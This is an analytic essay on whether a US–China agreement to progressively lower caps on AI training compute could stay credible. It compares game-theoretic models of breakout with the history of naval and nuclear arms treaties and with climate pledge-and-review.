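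Real governments would not know exactly when the other side will want to leave. Fearon gives this kind of unravelling little weight, because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about which round is the last, can prevent it. A treaty that lists ten years of cuts in advance would reduce that uncertainty by helping each side work out when the other will want to leave, which is one reason to be wary of it. Regular reviews would make the date less certain.

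*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model in which an agreement also has a deadline. A leading state and a follower six months behind agree to stop training stronger models, but both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so the two states need more monitoring, until it costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the states also did matching safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months.

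Gan's payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also analyses each review date separately, which leaves open whether governments that anticipated month 18.9 would break out earlier. But the mechanism would apply if a falling cap limited training runs and still let states buy chips, because that cap would also freeze capability while compute grew.

In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement that let B build up to A's level would look fairer to B, but A would have little more than a third as long to respond if B cheated. Bringing A down to B's level would avoid this, but would require a much larger sacrifice from A.

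### What if nobody can retaliate?

The repeated game assumes that the victim of a breakout can still race the following year. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer peace to a gunfight. The prospect of future dealings protects neither of them, however long they expect to live in the same town, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate.

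*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a state which develops superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could no longer punish a state with that advantage for anything, including breaking earlier treaties. If so, the years of P that are supposed to follow a breakout never arrive, and a high δ no longer helps, because a patient state also values its permanent victory more.

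Retaliation then has to come before the breakout succeeds. Gan uses payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a successful breakout. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is then enough to deter cheating, because a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 give an expected payoff of about 2.5, the same as restraint. That threshold is surprisingly low, but it depends on a modest payoff for a successful breakout. If that payoff were 10, the chance of detection would have to be at least 83 per cent.

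A state that breaks out may gain only a temporary lead. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader resumes after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts. The gunslinger comparison applies only if a temporary lead is enough to disable the rival.

### How much do leaders fear the technology?

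The argument so far assumes that a state would welcome a successful breakout. People who propose falling caps mostly believe that a breakout might kill everyone, including the people who ordered it. A state's incentives depend heavily on whether its leaders share that belief.

Leaders who see little danger may not want a deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always develop AI unsafely earn 68 each if no disaster occurs, while two who always develop it safely earn 59 each. Both players are better off racing until the risk of disaster reaches about 13 per cent. Above that, both would gain if they kept a promise to develop AI safely, but each would still be tempted to break it.

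Leaders who fear a loss of control over AI still more are not tempted to break out. Suppose T = 15, as in the first row of the table, and leaders value a loss of control at −100. If they think a breakout has a 10 per cent chance of ending that way, it is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5, slightly more than restraint at 3. At 11 per cent it is worth less than restraint. By the fourth cut, when a successful breakout is worth 22.6, they would have to put the risk at about 16 per cent to prefer restraint.

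Once T is below R, each state wants to keep to the cap as long as the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will. If the payoffs are R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a state will keep to the cap if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. But a state that strongly fears being left behind, and values S at −5, needs to be about 86 per cent sure of its rival.

Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if this were the only obstacle, because they could talk. That would be convincing if each government knew the other's fears. But a government that wanted its rival to stop would say it feared superintelligence whether or not it did, so talk alone may not provide 86 per cent confidence.

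*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how leaders' beliefs affect whether two states race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad leaders think the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If leaders think it would be mild, both states race. If they think it would be terrible, both pause even without an agreement. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. For some values, the leading state pauses while the other keeps racing because it still has a small chance to overtake. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to race.

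Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. They cite warnings from prominent researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence is rather indirect, since the payoffs that matter are those of the leaders who would order a breakout. President Trump's remark about winning with AI suggests a large T.

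Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model of two companies. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and a slower pace is the only equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A delay before rivals can see a new capability makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead.

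Real fear of AI is therefore the best answer to the commitment problem, but it has to last, because the fourth cut depends on what leaders believe in year four. Several quiet years under a cap could persuade them that the danger was exaggerated. They would then see AI as a large prize rather than the threat to themselves that their predecessors feared.

### New governments

The leaders who face a later cut may not be the ones who signed. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect of future policy, and Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the reasons states give less weight to the future. If the agreement has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending because a new government in either country rejects it, the effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the largest T at which restraint holds falls from 21 to about 11.5. In the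 table, T is already 15 on the first day, so the agreement would fail before the first cut.

Ten per cent a year may understate the risk that the United States would break its promise. Trump has dropped Biden's chip-export framework, and in 2018 he left the nuclear deal with Iran that Barack Obama had concluded in 2015. China's leadership changes less often, but no opposition party or independent court could hold a Chinese leader to a predecessor's promise. Governments can also change course without an election, as Japan did when it left the interwar naval treaties after officers who opposed them had gained influence.

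### Making it harder to break out

A state that cannot make its promise believable may be able to give up the means of breaking it. Fearon observes that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, because its rival then has less reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting others take compensating gains after one of them had won territory. With a compute cap, the equivalent is giving someone else control of the chips.

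A mutual shut-off switch could make the promise more believable. Chips might stop working unless both governments regularly renewed a permission code, so either could stop the other from breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to monitor how chips are used, and would give inspectors continuous physical access until these are ready. Letting a rival shut off a country's chips would be a much bigger concession. The rival could use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan and disable data centres that banks, hospitals and the armed forces rely on. A hacker who stole the codes could do the same.

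It might also recreate the gunslingers' problem, because in a crisis each side would want to switch off the other's chips first. The parties could avoid this with a switch that always stops both countries' chips together, though that would do more harm to whichever economy depended more on AI. A joint switch also wouldn't stop chips that a state made secretly without the mechanism, which is a serious gap if China builds up its own chip industry.

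The two states could instead keep most of their chips in third countries and use them remotely. A host government would cut off a state that broke the cap. But the host would have to withstand pressure from both superpowers, and it could seize the chips or demand payment for access. Neither military would want to run secret work there. China would hardly consider the joint US-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi neutral.

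In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal, which lengthened the time it would have needed to make a bomb. But Iran still had the equipment and knowledge to replace the uranium. After the United States left the deal, Iran enriched more and exceeded the agreed limit on its stockpile in 2019.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* mentions two more speculative ways to make a promise believable: AI-based lie detection to test whether leaders intend to honour a treaty, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. Lie detection could reveal only what today's leaders intend, and a government that controlled the AI systems might retrain them.

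Suppose a state in the game sends 99 per cent of its chips to third countries, so that its largest possible run at home falls from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. On the assumptions in the table, T then starts at 7 instead of 15 and passes 21 at the eighth cut instead of the fourth. The four extra years might be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe. But the state would have to send away two-thirds of its remaining chips with every cut to keep the temptation from growing at all.

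## What happened when rival powers agreed to successive arms limits?

Great powers have twice limited their most important weapons through a series of treaties. The United States, Britain and Japan capped their battleships in 1922 and most other warships in 1930, but Japan pulled out and the limits on fleet size ended in 1936. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 until their last treaty expired in February 2026. The powers destroyed many ships and missiles under these treaties, but mostly ones they already wanted to get rid of.

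### The Washington ratio

In 1921 the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, and Britain, weakened by four years of war, was struggling to keep up, according to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). That November the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building battleships and scrap some if the other naval powers did the same.

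On 6 February 1922, five powers signed a treaty limiting the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits applied fully only once the powers had replaced their old ships, and Britain began with 580,450 tons. But each power had to disable its surplus ships within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen. The US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* in November 1924, almost three months before the scrapping deadline.

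Japanese planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength rather than 60. They reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would have to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of that ratio. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as strong. Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, publicly asked for slightly more than 60 per cent. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* records that Hughes told the US ambassador in Tokyo to do his utmost to talk Japan out of it. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60.

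In return, Katō got an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, because the American fleet would have no strong base near Japan. Hughes gave up little, since he did not expect Congress to pay for such bases in peacetime.

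The deal also saved money. Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told the Japanese parliament that the country could now reduce military spending. The United States could have outbuilt Japan, so 60 per cent was probably a better ratio than Japan would have managed in a race. Japan was in much the same position as state B in the earlier example, which would accept a limit if the alternative was to fall further behind.

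### London, and the revolt in Japan

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the powers began to compete in building those instead. On 22 April 1930, in London, they agreed to limit those ships too. The three largest navies also agreed to scrap or disarm nine more battleships between them and to replace no battleships before 1937. The tonnages below come from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

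| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan thus came very close to 70 per cent overall. The negotiators handled the dispute over heavy cruisers by delaying part of the American programme. The United States planned to have fifteen by 1935 and agreed not to complete three more before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan would have 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage at first, then 68, 64 and finally 60 per cent as the three ships were completed. Most of the burden on Japan would come later, as it would for a state under a falling cap. But the treaty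 expired at the end of 1936 and called for a new conference in 1935, so Japanese officers could try to stop most of the decline before it happened.

Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the Naval General Staff (no relation to the navy minister of 1922), led the opposition to the treaty. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a March 1930 newspaper report in which he objected to the 60 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers and to a ban on new submarines before 1936. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how he then tried to appeal to the emperor. The navy claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by overriding the chief of staff, and the main opposition party and right-wing groups took up the charge. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi still got the treaty ratified. A nationalist shot him in November 1930,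 and he died the following year.

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the quarrel back well before London, to officers who had opposed the Navy Ministry's policy of arms limitation since the Washington conference. Their side won in 1933 and 1934, and the navy minister pushed many of the treaties' supporters into retirement.

### Japan leaves

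The Washington treaty ran to the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to leave then had to give two years' notice. In December 1934, Japan's Privy Council approved giving notice. Senior naval officers joyfully radioed the news to their squadrons, according to Papers Past's *Denounced by Japan*. Hull (1934) announced in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the US government had received the formal notice on 29 December. Japan's ambassador, Saito, said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy.

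Two days before the notice arrived, the US ambassador in Tokyo gave a different explanation. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, thought Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the United States would never build all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan had built close to its own limits, so its fleet's actual strength was well above 60 per cent of the American fleet's. In March 1934 Congress authorised a navy of full treaty strength. If the Americans built it, Japan's position would get worse under the same ratio.

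Grew also predicted that Japan would not invite a naval race. Japan already spent about 47 per cent of its budget on the army and navy, and its national debt was nearly as large as a year's national income. He expected Tokyo to compromise once the United States had built up its fleet, but Japan chose the race. Grew had judged the costs sensibly, but the officers gaining control of Japanese policy weighed them differently. The previous section's calculations of whether a state would gain by breaking out could be wrong for the same reason.

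At the conference that followed in London, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" low enough that Japan itself would have to cut its fleet substantially. This was the common ceiling from the example of states A and B. The chief American delegate, Davis, rejected it on 15 January 1936 (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*), arguing that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because some have longer sea routes or more distant possessions to defend. The United States had proposed instead that everyone reduce by the same proportion, which would have kept the ratio. Both governments offered to cut their fleets, but each favoured the formula that suited it.

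Japan walked out of the naval conference. Its Foreign Office had wanted to keep negotiating, while naval spokesmen demanded an early break, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936). Testimony to the US Senate, reproduced by ibiblio, says that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to renew the ratios.

### How the limits loosened for everyone

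The 1930 treaty contained an escalator clause. A party to its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines could exceed them if it thought that shipbuilding by a country not bound by those limits endangered its security. The other parties could then raise their own limits in proportion. Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 because, according to Time, Germany was rebuilding its navy. Japan then prepared to use it to keep more submarines, and the State Department did not object.

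In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty that limited the size and guns of each ship but not total tonnage. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

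A year later the Americans wanted larger ships as well. In March 1938, Hull admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any outside power had broken the size limits. But Japan would not say what it was building, and Hull thought this affected American security. Japanese naval circles answered that a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. On 30 June Britain, France and the United States raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain preferred a lower limit and said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938).

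The suspicion was correct, as Japan had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. This broke no treaty, because Japan's obligations had already ended. The escalator clauses let the remaining parties respond without abandoning their agreement altogether. But if a limit rises whenever an outsider exceeds it, its strictness depends on what outsiders build.

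### Why the naval limits failed

Japanese governments accepted a 60 per cent ratio in battleships for twelve years, and Katō Tomosaburō had obtained a strong position in Japan's own waters in exchange. The same ratio became intolerable when different people were in charge. Saito named it as the grievance, and Japan walked out over it. Grew noticed that the Japanese press said the country could not defend itself without parity and also boasted that its navy could easily defeat the American one. For many people the complaint was probably about status more than security.

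Domestic politics therefore explains Japan's departure better than the ratio does, although the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance. Takahashi, by then finance minister, was still resisting large increases in military spending when rebel soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936. The shift in power that Grew described gave the navy another reason to leave the treaty. Distrust over compliance mattered little until Japan had left.

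There is weaker evidence that the falling limit itself caused the breakdown. Japan proposed deeper cuts than the existing treaties required, as long as everyone had the same ceiling. But each new step needed another conference, which gave Japanese officers a chance to challenge the ratio again.

Historians have judged the treaties differently, often according to the worries of their own time. In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May describes how commentators of the 1920s praised Hughes's boldness, while those of the 1930s saw wishful thinking. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote the first serious history in 1940, thought the Washington conference had prevented an arms race but had relied too much on hope. Later work by Thomas Buckley and Roger Dingman emphasised domestic politics. May stresses that the order of the 1920s depended on the North American economy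 and collapsed in the Depression. Goldstein and Maurer blame the treaties for slowing British and American rearmament too much in the 1930s.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Depression probably helped the nationalists in Japan, and a treaty can prevent one arms race but leave the members that complied most faithfully badly prepared for the next.

### From a nuclear freeze to nuclear cuts

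The nuclear treaties began with a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, agreed in May 1972 at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,700. This unequal ratio also caused resentment, although it did the United States little harm because the Americans had more bombers and more advanced missiles. Many in Congress disliked the numbers, and Congress asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

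SALT II, which the two leaders signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings that would fall slightly. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, then 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250 and the United States only a few dozen. Opposition in the Senate was already strong when the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments still said they would respect its main terms, but President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

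The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) is the closest precedent for a falling cap because it set the dates and sizes of three successive cuts in advance. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, when each side had more than 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. It took effect in December 1994.

| Deadline | Missiles and bombers allowed to each side | Warheads allowed to each side |
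|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Both sides met the last deadline. Equal limits and detailed inspections helped, as did not having to negotiate the second or third step, but circumstances helped more. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and Russia inherited an ageing arsenal that it could not afford to maintain. The United States also wanted to save money, and it helped pay for dismantling weapons in Russia and its neighbours. The two governments were mostly getting rid of weapons they no longer needed.

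START II set the same limits for both sides, but they would have burdened Russia more because of the weapons the treaty banned. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1993. It would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. Russia had most of its warheads on such missiles, while the United States relied more on submarines, whose missiles could still carry several. To reach the permitted total, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford.

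The Russian parliament delayed its vote on START II for years, partly in anger at American and NATO military action in Iraq and Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty in 2000, but only on conditions about missile defence, which the United States did not meet. In June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

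Three weeks earlier, however, the two countries had signed another treaty, which limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. Each could choose which weapons to keep. Russia was thus willing to accept a lower limit than the one in the treaty it was about to reject, so the size of the cut is unlikely to explain the rejection. The mix of weapons, missile defence and Russian domestic politics were much greater obstacles.

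### New START and after

New START replaced these arrangements in February 2011. It gave each side seven years to meet limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both met them by February 2018. Once again the cuts suited both governments, since they were modernising smaller forces and no longer needed everything they had built in the Cold War.

Problems with New START arose after the limit had stopped falling. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the United States said that this violated the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month and linked the decision to American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. Distrust over compliance played a part, but Russia refused inspections largely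 because of the war.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they negotiated a successor. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that would include China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

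Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the United States in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said Washington was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles. New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones.

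Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not set limits or announce negotiations on them. Daryl Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls this useful but badly insufficient. He points out that the United States, Russia and China have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without a tangible result on disarmament.

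New START's limits were equal and had not fallen for eight years, so neither an unequal ratio nor recent cuts can explain its end. The war in Ukraine had ruined relations between the United States and Russia, and China's growing arsenal made a two-country treaty less attractive to Washington. In the 1930s, Britain similarly justified exceeding its naval limits by pointing to German ships, which the treaty did not cover. A cap on AI training would need to cover any third state that might catch up, or the two leaders would have the same excuse.

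### Does any of this carry over to compute?

A 35,000-ton battleship was still a useful weapon after ten years, and a nuclear warhead did much the same damage in 2001 as in 1991, but a fixed amount of training compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. START I took effect 40 months after it was signed. If AI developers tripled their algorithmic efficiency each year during such a delay, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would end up permitting a model that needed 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP at signing. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their proposed limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. At that rate, over a period as long as START I's seven years of cuts, the parties would have to lower the cap by a factor of about 2,200 just to hold capability constant.

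A falling cap that just keeps pace with better methods is closer to the freeze in SALT I than to the cuts in START, because neither side has to give up capability it already has. That ought to make the cap easier to obey. But the START cuts were easier in another way, since warheads were becoming less useful to governments that had far too many, while each FLOP becomes more useful as methods improve. The United States and China show no sign of wanting to get rid of AI capability as Russia wanted to get rid of old missiles, though that could change if their leaders come to fear it.

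The naval treaties addressed technical progress by restricting how far a navy could rebuild its old battleships. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that this restriction went against the established practice of constantly updating warships. MIRI's limit on further training of existing models has a similar purpose. However, an old hull limited how much a ship could be improved, and the improvements could not be quickly copied to other ships the way an improved model can be copied to other computers.

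Naval rivals also had more time to respond than AI rivals would. The *Yamato* took four years to build, so other navies could start on ships of their own before it was ready. Under the 1936 treaty, a party that wanted to exceed the size limits had to consult the others for three months. A state with enough chips could finish a large training run in that time.

The closest parallel to a cap on AI training compute may be the naval and nuclear cuts that were easy to reverse. Japan disarmed the battleship *Hiei* under the 1930 treaty but kept it as a training ship, then rebuilt it for war once the limits had expired. The United States kept warheads in storage. A state that obeys a cap on training runs can likewise keep using all its chips for inference and switch them back to training whenever it wants.

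START I suggests that rivals can carry out a series of cuts if they agree on every step at the start, whereas the naval powers reopened their ratio at each conference. But a fixed schedule suits compute badly because training methods improve unevenly. To avoid renegotiating each number, the parties could agree on a formula that lowers the cap whenever measured efficiency improves. They would then have to agree on how to measure efficiency, and a state that disliked the next cut could dispute the measurement.

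## Have climate and ozone agreements kept tightening?

Governments have tried two other ways of tightening a limit without negotiating a new treaty each time. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each state decides every five years how much more to do. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties decide together, and the decision binds all of them. The ozone limits tightened much faster, partly because the parties decided together but mainly because the chemicals were easier to give up.

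### How the Paris pledges work

Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of December 2015, which aims to keep global warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries had negotiated binding targets with one another. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, describe its replacement as "pledge and review". Each state writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The plan usually includes a target for greenhouse gas emissions. Between rounds, the parties assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, but do not tell any state what to do. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

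Each new climate pledge is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". The International Energy Agency calls this a ratcheting mechanism in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. But each state judges for itself what counts as going further, and states face no penalty for a weak pledge or a missed target.

A state can also easily satisfy the rule while slowing its cuts. Suppose it promised to cut its emissions by 40 per cent by 2030 and now promises 45 per cent by 2035. The new pledge goes further, but it adds only five percentage points in five years. A similar rule for compute caps would have the same weakness. If states lowered a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 8 × 10^23 after a year, they could call it progress. But if training became three times as efficient in that year, the strongest legal model would match one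 trained a year earlier with 2.4 times the compute the old cap allowed.

### The latest round

Climate pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but about 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on that year's findings by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By 9 November 2025, 113 parties had submitted pledges, as reported in Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). A year later the number had reached 167, according to a draft text for the 2026 climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Most states eventually submitted pledges, but many were more than a year late.

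Each year, UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if states keep their pledges, and how much if they continue their current policies.

| UNEP report | If states keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The new pledges lowered projected warming by much less than the 2025 figures suggest. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method and projects that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel another 0.1°C. By October 2026 the projection was back at 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The withdrawal probably explains part of that rise.

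The UN's climate secretariat adds up the pledges separately. Its 2026 synthesis covers 154 countries and finds that their plans would bring emissions 6 per cent below the 2019 level by 2035, or 9 per cent if they also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 per cent. The secretariat's 2025 estimate was a 10 per cent cut, but the secretariat had to guess at many missing pledges and still counted the United States.

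By the IEA's figures, climate pledges became much stronger in the second round and weaker in the third. The pledges of 2016 implied that carbon dioxide emissions from energy would grow by 0.6 per cent a year. Those made around the Glasgow summit of 2021 implied a fall of about 1 per cent a year until 2030. The newest pledges imply growth of 0.4 per cent a year until 2035, or a fall of 0.3 per cent a year if conditional targets are included.

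The pledges behind this average differ widely. Advanced economies' new pledges imply that their energy emissions will fall by 5.5 per cent a year, while developing economies' imply growth of 2.6 per cent a year. Pledge and review makes it easy for states in very different positions to join, but it has no mechanism to make the slower ones speed up.

### Pledges or cheaper technology?

Supporters of the Paris Agreement point to the fall in projected warming over a longer period. The draft text for the 2026 summit says that some projections made before the agreement were above 4°C, while current projections are about 2.6°C. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, credits the policies and targets adopted since Paris with about one degree less warming.

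The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. rejects this comparison in *The Paris Delusion*. He argues that the old projections assumed an enormous growth in coal use that was never going to happen, and that much of the improvement therefore comes from correcting this mistake. He also points out that carbon dioxide emissions per unit of global economic output fell at about the same rate in the eight years after Paris as in the eight years before. The rate is now roughly 2 per cent a year. This is good evidence against a large Paris effect, though progress might have slowed without the agreement.

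Cheaper technology mattered. Keywan Riahi, who led the study that introduced the old worst-case scenario, says in Denver7's *Climate scientists drop worst case warming scenario* that the cost of renewable energy, particularly solar and wind, fell by almost 90 per cent in 10 to 15 years. UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, but also that climate policies have reduced emissions.

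Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because government subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap. But many of those subsidies began before 2015, and five years of reviews and new pledges have made little difference, even though clean energy kept getting cheaper. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies, puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), slightly above its estimate of 2.6°C for 2021 to 2024. Its projection if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets did not change in the latest round.

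### Why pledges tend to be small

The economist Bård Harstad's *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2022) offers an explanation of why states pledge so little under this system. In his model, each state proposes only its own contribution, and then all the states must approve the whole set. If a state pledges too little, another may refuse and delay the agreement. No state knows exactly how much delay the others will tolerate, so each adds something to its pledge to be safe. The more uncertain a state is about this, the more weight it gives to the others' interests. But different pledges could generally have made all the states better off.

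Under Kyoto, by contrast, countries compared their contributions and made conditional offers, according to the slides for Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. A state could therefore offer a larger cut in exchange for a larger cut by another state.

A simple version of the model shows what each method does to ambition. Suppose *n* identical states have joined an agreement. A state that cuts its emissions by *x* units pays a cost of *x*²/2, and each unit that anyone cuts is worth 1 to every state. A state that ignores the others cuts 1 unit. If it gives the other members' interests a weight of *w*, where its own have a weight of 1, it cuts

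x = 1 + w(n − 1)

With ten members and full cooperation, *w* is 1 and each state cuts 10 units. If pledge and review reduces *w* to 0.1, each state cuts only 1.9 units.

Less ambitious terms attract more members, however. A state that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. Its departure reduces the total cut by 2w(n − 1) units, because the remaining members also do less, but it saves w(n − 1) + w²(n − 1)²/2 in costs. It gains nothing by leaving as long as

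n ≤ 1 + 2/w

When *w* is 1, the agreement can keep only 3 members, and each cuts 3 units. When *w* is 0.1, it can keep 21 members, and each still cuts 3 units. In a world of 21 states, total cuts are therefore 27 units under the strict agreement, including 1 from each of the 18 outsiders, and 63 under the lenient one.

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2023) argues that a fuller model that includes investment in technology is consistent with the move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Kyoto committed 37 countries to emissions cuts averaging 5 per cent, while 167 parties have submitted new pledges under Paris.

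The argument for Paris is much weaker if only two states matter. In the example, the strict agreement can keep three members, so the United States and China could cooperate fully, cutting 2 units each, without either wanting to leave. Pledge and review would reduce each state's cut to 1.1 without adding members. The two states would do better to make conditional offers to each other and perhaps use pledges later to bring in the others. But the example assumes that members carry out what they agree, and getting them to do so may be the harder problem for a compute cap.

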